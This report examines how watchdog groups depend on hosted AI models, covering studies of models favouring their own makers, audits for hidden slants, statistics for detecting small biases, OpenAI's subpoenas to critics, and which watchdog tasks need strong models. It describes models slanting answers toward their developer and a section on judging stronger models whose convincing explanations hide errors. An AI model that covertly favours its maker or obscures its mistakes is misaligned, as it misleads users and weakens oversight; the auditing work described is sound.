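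Betley and colleagues warn against using their tests to rank companies because they developed most of them on Claude. Results also differ between studies. OpenAI's models favoured their maker in Finke and Casper's test but not in the investment question. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that even Gemini strongly preferred itself when asked to match company and model names with good and bad words. A group therefore can't assume that a model's score on one task applies to lobbying summaries.

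### What a tool's maker can do about it

Lehr and colleagues ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models and found a way to switch off a model's preference for itself. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o matched words in its own favour over Claude 90% of the time. Through the API the figure was 51%, about the same as chance, probably because the website's system prompt tells the model it is ChatGPT. When the researchers added that information to the API version, the figure rose to 91%. When they told the model it was Claude, the figure fell below 1%.

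A tool's maker can use this finding by leaving the model's name out of the prompt. But newer models may identify their developer without that cue, and matching words is a very different task from summarising a filing.

Hiding the name of the company under scrutiny may work better. Betley and colleagues had coding agents choose the best of four answers to each question. The same model had written all four, but the file attributed them at random to different models. Claude Code chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 more often than those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of questions. A general instruction to use only information suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. When the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers, both became unbiased.

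The lobbying monitor could likewise replace company names with codes before sending filings to the model, then restore the names afterwards. But without the client's name, the model often can't spot disguised data-centre lobbying, and it may still recognise its owner from the description. The group could use one request with the names to find relevant filings and another without the names to write the summaries.

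### Models as voting advisers

Voting advice is a demanding test of neutrality, because a small slant could move many votes. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to recommend a party to each of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave it each person's views on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to that person.

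The researchers compared its choices with those of a simple formula like the ones voting-advice websites use. For each issue, they multiplied the distance between the voter's and a party's positions on an 11-point scale by the issue's importance. They then added up the results, and the party with the lowest total was the best match. Party positions came from a survey of political experts.

Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters. For just over half of voters, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and for about 12% it recommended a worse match. People with little interest in politics stood to gain most, so a chatbot could help the citizens whom voting-advice websites tend not to reach.

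Gemini recommended the far-right AfD more often than the formula did (to 29% of voters, against 19% to 20%) and the left-wing Die Linke less often (to less than 2%, against 5%). Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula would have matched with other parties on the right, so Gemini usually identified the voter's broad political camp but picked a different party within it.

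Nothing in the study suggests that Google wanted this. News coverage may have made the AfD more prominent in the training data, or Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. Atkinson and Saproza couldn't trace the cause. An earlier study they cite found that GPT-3.5 overestimated support for Die Linke when predicting 2017 votes. The formula is not perfectly neutral either, since someone had to choose its three issues. But anyone can inspect and criticise the formula, which nobody outside Google can do with Gemini's reasons.

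Ball and Hackemann criticise most tests of political bias for covering only one country, a few topics or the left–right scale. For many watchdogs, it is more useful to test whether the model treats one party or company differently from another, which doesn't require locating the political centre.

### Auditing without an agreed neutral answer

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, built a method around such comparisons. An auditor chooses a model to examine, a subject in which its provider might have an interest, and a group of models from other companies. The auditor asks all the models the same questions, then checks whether the chosen model differs from the others by more than they usually differ from one another.

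The method measures the difference in two ways. The first converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the average distance between one model's answers and the others'. This takes little computation, but it also picks up harmless differences in style. The second has another AI model score each answer for evasiveness, refusals and framing. For each question, the auditor subtracts the comparison models' median score from the tested model's score, then takes the median of those differences.

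Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked eight models 50 questions about sensitive subjects involving Meta. On a 10-point scale, the typical deviation of the official Meta AI chatbot was 2.5 to 2.75 points higher than that of the comparison models, depending on the judge. Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model from the same family, showed no significant deviation. Similarly, on subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 deviated strongly on DeepSeek's own service but not on Amazon's cloud. A watchdog therefore needs to test the service it uses, because results for the same model on another host may not apply.

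To check that the method responds to real differences, the researchers trained a small model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek and Claude. The measured deviation rose with the share of DeepSeek answers. They also used 100 questions on sensitive American subjects as a control. DeepSeek showed no significant deviation on these, but the distance measure wrongly flagged two other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Meta chatbot. The AI judges cleared both, so the researchers recommend using the distance measure only as a first screen.

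The result depends on which models are compared. The comparison group was mostly Western, and a group of Chinese models might have made a different model look unusual. If every company's model softened criticism of the AI industry, none would stand out. The method also examines one chosen subject at a time, so it can confirm a suspected slant but won't find one that nobody thought to look for. An unusual answer doesn't prove that the provider intended it, or even that it is wrong.

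### Why small slants escape small groups

Suppose the lobbying monitor's owners want to know whether their model describes its provider's lobbying more favourably than a rival model does. They classify each summary as favourable or not. If 55% of their model's summaries are favourable and 50% of the rival's are, how many summaries do they need to detect the difference?

The usual formula for comparing two percentages is:

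n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of responses from each model, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of a is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are really the same. The value of b is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the group's figures:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

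That makes about 3,120 summaries altogether. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller slants quickly become much harder to detect.

| Rise in favourable answers | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 70% | 90 |
| From 50% to 60% | 385 |
| From 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| From 50% to 52% | 9,800 |

With 200 summaries from each model, the group would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the five-point slant. It could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. A small test that finds no difference therefore rules out a large bias, but it could easily miss a slant of a few points.

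The formula also assumes that the responses are independent, meaning that one doesn't help predict another. Ten summaries of the same filing aren't independent because they will resemble one another. If their correlation is 0.3, the group needs 3.7 times as many responses, or almost 5,800 per model. No AI company files enough lobbying reports in a year to provide 1,560 separate examples, so the group would have to insert the company's name into other organisations' filings.

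Testing one model on matched pairs of summaries, as in the cement-company swap, takes fewer filings because each filing serves as its own comparison. If the owner's name turns 10% of the summaries favourable and 5% unfavourable, again a net shift of five points, about 470 filings would be enough.

The model can write these summaries cheaply, but somebody has to judge them. At a minute each, the 3,120 summaries in the first design would take 52 hours to judge, and the 940 in the paired design almost 16. An AI judge would be faster, but the group would need to check it for bias too. The group would also have to make sure its questions don't violate OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing. It has to repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model, because the old responses came from a version that its readers no longer get.

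## Does dependence change what watchdogs do when nobody cuts them off?

Dependence may change what watchdogs do even when nobody cuts them off, but the evidence is limited. Studies have linked industry money to research that favors the industry on medicines, tobacco and sugar. For AI, the evidence is mostly journalists' worries and a few documented legal demands, rather than a count of stories that a newsroom softened or dropped. Some philosophers would say that such a count matters less than it seems, because a provider's unchecked power over a watchdog is a harm even if the provider never uses it.

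### Infrastructural capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to take over the agencies that regulate them. Later writers distinguished capture by money, such as the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry, from capture by outlook, when officials come to equate the industry's interest with the public's. Media scholars extended the idea to the press, which also monitors business but has no legal powers.

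Infrastructural capture is a later addition, from research on newspapers' dependence on Google and Facebook. It occurs when a watchdog can't keep operating without physical or digital resources supplied by the organisations it watches. By 2015, roughly a third of visits to news sites came from search engines and another third from social media. A reporter could write a story in a Google document, add Google's data on what people search for, and rely on Facebook to bring in readers. Google also trained more than 4,000 American journalists to use its tools in one year, about a tenth of the country's journalists.

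American newsrooms once depended on Western Union's telegraph lines, and the company used that position to secure coverage that suited its business. But infrastructural capture describes only a watchdog's position, and a watchdog in that position may or may not change its coverage. A reporter who relies on Google for readers can still criticise Google.

On a strict reading, the lobbying monitor is not captured, because its three owners could change models, or go back to keyword searches and miss some filings. But success can make a tool more dependent. If readers came to expect the monitor to cover every filing each quarter, which three people can't do by hand, its owners would be closer to capture.

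### Newsrooms that rely on AI companies

In the Oxford Internet Institute's *The elephant in the room*, the researcher Felix Simon applied this idea to AI. He pointed out that newsrooms own few of the AI tools they use, and a few companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon own much of the rest. Some of these companies already influenced how stories reached readers, and with AI they also supply the tools for producing those stories.

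Interviews with 121 news workers at 33 American, British and German publishers in 2021 and 2022 support the point about ownership. All 33 relied on platform companies for AI in some way, for example to transcribe recordings, read scanned documents or host their data. The main reason was cost. A British developer said that building a tool could take several people a full year and cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, while renting Google's might cost a fraction of that.

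About a quarter of the interviewees saw the companies as ordinary service providers. One likened AI services to plumbing, and another said his company would simply replace Amazon's synthetic voice with Google's or Microsoft's. Most were uneasy, including a data manager who compared changing suppliers to moving a factory while it was still running. Both views can be right, because a publisher can replace a voice service much more easily than the cloud system that holds its archive and customer records. A small tool that only sends text to a model is closer to the voice service.

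One American manager worried that a platform might secretly adjust its AI services to gain an advantage over publishers, and doubted that outsiders would notice. But the interviews covered what publishers used, why they used it and how they felt about it, and did not test whether anyone had changed a story. Nearly all of them took place before ChatGPT came out, so newsrooms may depend more heavily on AI companies now.

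The interviewees mostly worked for large publishers. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that small independent outlets are Big Tech's clients rather than its partners, because they buy all their infrastructure off the shelf. A three-person newsletter has little to bargain with because it lacks the archive or prestige that a large publisher can offer an AI company.

### Power that nobody uses

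The political philosopher Philip Pettit traces his account of freedom to the republican thinkers of ancient Rome. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but the slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind and nothing would stop him. Pettit calls this domination. People under domination often learn to flatter the powerful and avoid annoying them, but it is a harm even if they don't.

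Under this theory, vague rules for hosted models matter more than they first appear to. OpenAI prohibits lobbying without defining it, and Anthropic decides how to read its own exemption for journalism. A tenants' association that isn't sure whether it may ask ChatGPT for help with a letter might decide not to ask. Enforcement figures won't include that decision, because no model refused a request and no company suspended an account.

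Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that unused power limits freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. On this view, a group that is almost certain to keep its access has lost very little freedom. The comparison with slavery is also weak, because the group chose its provider and can leave, and the provider has to obey contract and competition law.

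Pettit's theory can accommodate these differences, because it treats a power as less dominating when the law restrains it or people can easily escape it. The theory mainly changes what counts as a remedy. A provider can break a promise to treat critics well, so a watchdog needs an enforceable right or a workable alternative. Anthropic is in much the same position, because the US Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the June restrictions.

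### Printers, banks and model providers

One objection is that everyone depends on suppliers. A newspaper needs a printer, a phone company and a bank, but few people would say its bank controls its reporting. The usual reply is that a printer is easy to replace and has no stake in the story. The table compares several suppliers on both points.

| Supplier | Easy to replace? | Does the customer report on it? |
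|---|---|---|
| A local newspaper's printer | Usually | Rarely |
| A charity's bank | With some trouble | Rarely |
| Western Union, for early newsrooms | No | Sometimes |
| Google Search, for a news site | No | Often |
| OpenAI, for the lobbying monitor | Yes, after testing | Yes |

By the first test, a hosted model is more like a printer than like Google Search. But a replacement provider may have the same conflict of interest, as Anthropic would if the lobbying monitor's owners switched to it from OpenAI. The owners could use each company's model to read the other's filings, which should work where the two companies disagree. It would help less with data centres, because both companies belong to the same trade group.

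Even a supplier that is easy to replace, such as a phone company, can do harm before the customer finds out. In 2015 Vodafone Australia admitted that an employee had gone through the phone records of a reporter, who was also a customer, after she wrote a story critical of the company. Slanted summaries from an AI model raise a similar problem because the model's omissions look like ordinary editing, unlike the visible gap left when a printer deletes a sentence.

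The objection is therefore convincing for a charity that uses a model to track hospital waiting times, but much weaker for a group that reports on AI companies.

### How money and data shape research

The best measurements of industry influence come from outside technology. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) review several in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Research funded by drug and device makers reports higher effectiveness than other research does, and tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Reviews by researchers with soda-industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity.

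Funding can shape a field without anyone being dishonest. Researchers differ in the questions they ask and the methods they prefer, and a company can fund those whose approach already suits it. Those researchers then publish more, win better jobs and become editors and reviewers, which spreads their approach through the field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". For example, drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The money hadn't changed those scientists' minds, so asking them whether it had would not have revealed its influence.

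The evidence about technology companies is weaker. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its awards or fellowships, but only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledged the company's funding. This suggests that some researchers don't disclose the funding, though some recipients may have published nothing that needed a disclosure. The finding also doesn't show that the funding changed their results.

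A company can also shape research through the data it supplies. In a project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on how teenagers use its platform. The laboratories may not request the posts that the teenagers saw. Meta's research had found that material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Meta may have good privacy reasons for withholding the posts, but the laboratories can't check this finding without seeing them.

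Bak-Coleman and colleagues also suggest that researchers who depend on a platform's API may hesitate to publish work based on scraped data, for fear of losing access. X gave them some reason to worry when it told researchers to delete their existing data or pay $42,000 a month. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't count how many papers were withheld. About half the researchers surveyed by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research said they worried about legal action, but that figure doesn't show how many held back work.

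Self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves little evidence. Researchers could compare newsrooms' coverage of an AI company before and after it gave them money, using similar newsrooms that received none as a control, but they would still miss stories that reporters never proposed.

### Grants and free credits

The *Media Capture Report* (2026), by the American campaign group MediaJustice, lists three ways technology owners are capturing the media: buying outlets, controlling platforms, and providing funding and AI partnerships. Its examples of ownership, such as Jeff Bezos ending the Washington Post's presidential endorsements, show more direct influence than a grant gives, because an owner can give orders while a funder usually has to rely on the recipient wanting more funding.

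Google offered €150 million to European journalism projects while it faced antitrust charges in Europe. Grants don't guarantee friendly coverage, though the timing invites suspicion. Full Fact commented publicly on Google's motives after losing the company's support, which shows that a former recipient can speak out. Its example doesn't show what current recipients might leave unsaid.

Free credits create a different dependence from cash because a charity can spend them only on the provider's own services, whereas it could spend a cash grant on testing a rival's model. This matters little for the lobbying monitor, whose bill is small. But a group that ran as much text as Full Fact does through a hosted model could have to close its service if it lost the credits.

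### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The clearest case of pressure on AI watchdogs came through the courts. In 2025, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents or testimony) as part of the company's legal battle with Elon Musk. OpenAI suggested that the groups were connected to Musk. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that the groups considered the demands far too broad and a form of intimidation.

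One subpoena went to Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistle-blower protection at large AI companies. Another went to Nathan Calvin of Encode personally. In an account reproduced in *OpenAI #15* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Calvin says a sheriff's deputy delivered it as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private communications about the bill, among other things. Calvin said nothing in public until the governor had signed the bill, but he said his reason was tactical, to avoid distracting from it.

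Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated that this saved thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, an article in The Verge. A $10,000 legal bill would equal more than 15 years of the lobbying monitor's spending on Gemini 4 Carbon.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied trying to silence anyone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, and OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said having a deputy deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had only commented on SB 53 and had not opposed it, although The Verge reported that the company had publicly fought the bill.

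OpenAI could reasonably ask who funds a group that intervenes in a lawsuit, but it is harder to see why it needed Encode's documents about a state bill to find out. Mowshowitz, a severe critic of OpenAI, accepts that subpoenas are routine but argues that these were unusually broad. In its subpoena to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another small watchdog, OpenAI asked for all the group's funding sources and all documents about changes to OpenAI's structure. A federal jury later rejected Musk's suit because he had filed it too late, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI's demands were fair.

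The subpoenas show that OpenAI was willing to put expensive pressure on small critics. They are not evidence that it exploited the critics' dependence on its models, because it could have sent the same demands to a group that had never used ChatGPT. Mowshowitz noted in their favour that OpenAI and xAI were mainly using the courts and not their control over their own AI systems.

### Would punishing critics backfire?

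A provider that cut off a newsroom for a hostile article would alarm its other customers, who might wonder what they could safely say. The subpoenas brought OpenAI bad publicity, and its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, criticised them openly, but the company did not immediately back down. Kwon defended the demand to Encode and then the one to Johnston.

Critics also use providers' models to scrutinize those providers. Mowshowitz used GPT-5 to go through OpenAI's nine requests to Calvin, because he thought it fairest to judge the company with its own model. He still concluded that the seventh request, the one Calvin had complained about, was damning. Betley and colleagues similarly ran bias tests on Anthropic's Claude. None of the best-documented losses of model access, including FiscalNote's rebuke and the Fable 5 shutdown, was a punishment for criticism.

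These critics had large audiences or academic standing, so suspending them would probably have made news. A small charity has less of this protection. A provider can decline to renew the charity's free credits without giving a reason, and the charity may never know whether its last report affected the decision.

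## How capable a model do these tools need?

Empowerment tools can do most of their work with a modest model. Transcribing meetings, sorting documents and summarising comments are threshold tasks, for which a model is good enough once it reaches a certain level of accuracy. A few tasks, such as negotiation, litigation, computer security and uncovering what someone has deliberately hidden, are contests, where the result depends on how strong the model is compared with the other side's.

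A task becomes a contest when somebody adapts to the tool. A lobbyist who learns how a monitor flags filings can reword the next one to avoid being flagged, whereas a council meeting doesn't get harder to transcribe when a watchdog buys better software. Sorting public comments is a threshold task until a campaign floods the consultation with machine-written letters and officials also have to work out which ones are real.

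Watchdogs mostly ask for help with threshold tasks. The German groups that Steffen and Mihaljević interviewed most wanted better search across text, audio and video, and were open to automatic transcription. Many distrusted software that classifies posts as extremist, partly because they feared that using it would weaken their evidence in court.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built its AI mediator, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) dates the experiments to April and May 2023, so the results are now old.

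People usually deliberated in groups of five. Each member privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One version of Chinchilla drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The machine combined these predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group. Members ranked those statements and criticised the winner, and the machine then wrote revised versions for them to rank again.

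To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who received some training and was promised a bonus for popular statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, which improved their ratings, but members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer, though no better at including the minority's view. Groups ended up less divided only with the machine's help, not when people just read one another's opinions.

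An old model was therefore good enough to beat briefly trained amateurs. But a charity couldn't reproduce the machine just by downloading a newer model, because DeepMind had trained both parts on people's ratings and rankings. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tried the method on Gemma 2, a downloadable model with 9 billion parameters. Giving the program 50 draft statements to choose from, instead of one, did not clearly improve its results on an automatic score, and a simpler way of picking the best draft did better. No group of people judged the results, so the experiment shows only that the method can run on a small model.

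Some critics object to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus. Using a more capable model wouldn't resolve this objection, since it would only make the machine better at producing consensus.

### Sorting what the public says

A natural threshold for a model that sorts comments is how often two people agree on the sorting. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), from the British government's Incubator for AI, applied this threshold to Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations. Consult proposes a list of themes, officials edit it, and a language model then assigns themes to each response. In a consultation on disability benefits, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. They left the themes it had assigned unchanged in 73% of cases, while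 two people reviewing the same response agreed completely in 65%.

The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, but the comparison favored the tool. Reviewers corrected Consult's answers, and two people who correct the same draft will usually differ more from each other than from the draft. It would have been fairer to have them assign themes from scratch. The corrections hardly changed which themes were most common, moving each by half a place on average, which is stronger evidence for Consult. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so the tool's main fault was missing themes.

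*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 1,260 comments about a US rule on what shops must stock if they accept food stamps. On 150 comments that people had labelled, Mistral Medium correctly recognised whether the writer supported the rule 95.6% of the time, followed by Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model, at 94.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 93.5% and GPT-5.4 at 92.7%. The gap between first and last is about four comments, so the models effectively tied.

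The models differed much more when they had to name each comment's main argument. Gemini and GPT-5.4 each used about 235 different labels, Llama 162 and Mistral 137. More labels could mean closer reading or needlessly fine distinctions, and there is no agreed answer to check against. Najera and colleagues warn that models can score well on identifying support and opposition and still differ greatly in which arguments officials see. In a smaller exercise with 40 comments, a human reader who had seen all the models' labels often settled on an interpretation that none of the models had offered.

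Very small models can do useful work if the design makes their answers easy to check. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, to find topics in 4,322 responses to an EU consultation about a planned consumer law. The model had to support every topic with an exact quotation, and a program then compared the quotations with the original responses. The program matched 99.1% of the 20,951 quotations and could identify the roughly 190 it couldn't match. This check can't show whether the model chose the right topic or overlooked another.

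Interpretation remains hard even for large models. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of identifying which aspects of the story were stressed in 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Human coders consistently outperformed generative models such as GPT and Claude, and smaller language models sometimes outperformed them too. A group that wants this kind of analysis may gain more from labelling examples by hand than from paying for a bigger model.

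### Fact-checking with a small model

Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), in *ClaimCheck*, built a fact-checker on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model small enough for a consumer graphics card. The model works in steps, writing search queries, summarising the articles they return, combining the evidence, searching again if something is missing and giving a verdict. On 500 real claims from fact-checking organisations, it chose the correct verdict from four options 76.4% of the time.

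GPT-4o with web search scored 74.6%, even though, unlike ClaimCheck, it could find articles published after each claim, including the fact-checks that supplied the right answers. A version of Qwen3 eight times as large did no better on a sample of 100 claims. Without any evidence to read, the small model scored only 52%, so most of its success came from the searches and the division of labour. ClaimCheck therefore depends on Google's search results but not on OpenAI.

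GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's frontier models. It is also unclear whether ClaimCheck's 76.4% accuracy passes the threshold. About 61% of the claims were false, so a program that called every claim false would score that much. ClaimCheck gets almost one verdict in four wrong, an error rate that is acceptable for a reporter deciding what to investigate but far too high for publishing the verdicts.

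Models are particularly weak at checking numbers. *NumPert* (2025) tested models on claims with altered figures and found that some accepted claims the changes had made false. Open-weight models did slightly better than proprietary ones on false claims. For a lobbying monitor, an ordinary program that compares the amounts in a summary with those in the filing would be a cheaper safeguard than a stronger model.

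### When agents bargain

A model that is otherwise good enough can fall short when an opponent has a stronger one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, who let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without approving each deal. In two of the four runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

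For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as employees with the stronger agent rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from the Haiku run. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference. This was a small, friendly market among colleagues, so the dollar amounts may not apply elsewhere. But a tenant with a weak agent could be just as unaware of a bad deal.

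In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger simulation in which nine models haggled over cars, electronics and houses. Stronger models generally got better prices. When they tested six versions of one model against one another, the larger versions won bigger discounts as buyers and gave away less as sellers.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers facing the same weak seller, but by up to 14.9 points between sellers facing the same weak buyer, possibly because only the seller knew the wholesale price. In *Project Deal*, which had no rule giving only sellers this information, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally. If knowledge explains the difference, a tenants' association might gain more from finding out what its landlord can afford than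 from using a better bargaining agent.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that a model's general ability only partly predicts how well it negotiates. They ran 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and price of goods, in which only the buyer knew how much it was likely to sell. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best. But a model's maker was a better predictor than its general ability of which side got the larger share of the gains. The best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%.

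Instructions mattered a great deal in this experiment, unlike in *Project Deal*. The instruction about how patient to be accounted for about 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain. A small group can change that instruction for free. It can also prevent loss-making contracts with a short program that calculates the profit before the agent signs. Part of this contest is therefore a threshold task, and the group needs a stronger model only for the rest.

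### Better agents and more of them

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways in which one side can be better equipped with AI agents. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. Quality covers intelligence, speed, reliability, access to other software and a suitable temperament. Quantity is the number of agents someone can run at once. The advantages compound, because a company with thousands of excellent agents can do things that a person with one mediocre agent can't.

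Most threshold tasks need a model that is available and meets a basic level of quality. Sharp and colleagues expect that falling costs could make "good enough" agents widely accessible, even if the best remain better. Such agents would suit a charity that sorts letters or fills in benefit forms. They would help less in a dispute with a company that can afford many copies of the best model.

A watchdog can also lose to an opponent whose model is no better than its own if the opponent runs far more agents. Suppose a trade group uses 1,000 agents to write distinct, plausible comments on a proposed rule, and a charity has one agent to investigate who is behind them. Giving the charity a slightly better model won't close that gap. Sharp and colleagues mention flooded consultations as a risk but also point out that agents could help small campaigns draft proposals and organise. Their paper is a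 framework for studying these effects and doesn't measure which is larger.

### Judging a stronger model

An overseer may have to assess a system more capable than its own. Researchers have tried two main methods to help weaker judges. In debate, two strong models argue opposite sides, and a person or weaker model judges who is right. In critique, one model points out flaws in another's answer. Both methods are based on the assumption that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Results have been mixed, and debate has tended to help most when the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't.

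A judge who relies on a model's own explanation has a harder job. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models, three small and four much larger, on how well their explanations helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to score among the worst on all five sets of questions, so their mistakes, though fewer, were harder to catch.

The owners of a lobbying monitor face this problem if they upgrade its model. They would get fewer wrong answers but might accept more of those that remain. Quotations, like those in the EU consultation tool, are safer than explanations because a reader can compare them with the filing. The owners could also have models from two rival companies argue over whether a filing concerns data centres, then check the evidence each one cites.

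### How average scores hide false accusations

A monitor that overlooks a suspicious filing loses a story, but one that wrongly accuses a lobbyist may lose its reputation or face a lawsuit. A single score often treats these errors as equally serious. F1, a common score, combines the share of real cases a tool finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

Software that looks for invented references in scientific papers shows how misleading this can be. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such checkers on correct citations and on 14 types of faulty ones, from invented papers to real papers with the wrong authors. The last column below, calculated from the paper's results, shows what share of a tool's flags would be right if only 1% of citations were faulty.

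| Checker | Faulty citations caught | Correct citations flagged | F1 | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 0.63 | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 15% | 0.71 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 0.73 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 0.89 | 5% |
| Fixed rules, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 0.98 | 21% |

Llama and DeepSeek had almost the same F1, but DeepSeek wrongly flagged almost five times as many correct citations. The four models with the most false alarms were all downloadable, but Llama is also downloadable and raised far fewer than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which flagged 41% of correct citations.

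The formula for the last column is:

share of flags that are right = d × p ÷ [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here d is the share of faulty items the tool catches, f is the share of correct items it flags, and p is the share of all items that are faulty. When p is small, the tool can flag more correct items than faulty ones, even if f is low.

If 200 of the lobbying monitor's 20,000 filings conceal work on data centres, a monitor with Sonnet's error rates would find 183 of them but also wrongly flag nearly 3,200 others. At a minute each, checking all the flags would take 56 hours. Error rates for citations won't carry over exactly to lobbying, but any search for something rare has the same problem with false flags.

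The last checker in the table does much better because it works in two stages. A rule-based program looks up each citation in databases and settles the clear cases, and the language model checks only the doubtful ones. At its error rates, the monitor's owners would have about 930 flags to check, which would take less than 16 hours. Kim and colleagues treat the checker's performance as an upper limit because they designed its rules alongside the test. Giving a model direct access to the databases was less successful. GPT-5.1 caught more faulty citations this way, but its false alarm rate rose from 41% to 48% because it tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found nothing.

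### What the lobbying monitor needs

Most of the monitor's steps are threshold tasks, and some need no model at all.

| Step | Kind of task | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Download filings and compare amounts | Threshold | An ordinary program |
| Transcribe hearings | Threshold | A small model |
| Sort filings by policy area | Threshold | A small model, tested on hand-labelled filings |
| Copy out the words that support each label | Threshold | A small model and a program to check the quotation |
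| Summarise filings | Threshold | A modest model, preferably not the client's own |
| Find disguised data-centre lobbying | Contest | A frontier model with background documents |
| Decide whether to name someone | Neither | A person |

Lobbyists who want to disguise their work can use the same models as the people monitoring them. A lobbyist could paste a draft description into a chatbot, ask what it reveals, and reword it until the chatbot no longer mentions data centres. The monitor then needs a model that can connect the vague wording with other records, such as the client's planning applications or electricity purchases. Even the most capable model can't make that connection if the records don't exist.

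The owners can therefore reserve the expensive model for the filings that need it. If a small model narrowed the 20,000 filings down to 1,000 doubtful ones, Gemini 4 Carbon could read 10,000 tokens about each, ten times as much as before, and write a 500-token answer. That would cost about $50 a quarter, instead of $160 for reading everything. The owners would have to check a random sample of the filings the small model did not pass on, since Carbon could not catch mistakes in those.

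This arrangement also limits the damage if a provider withdraws the frontier model. The monitor could still sort, quote and summarise every filing on time while its owners looked for another model to examine the thousand doubtful ones.

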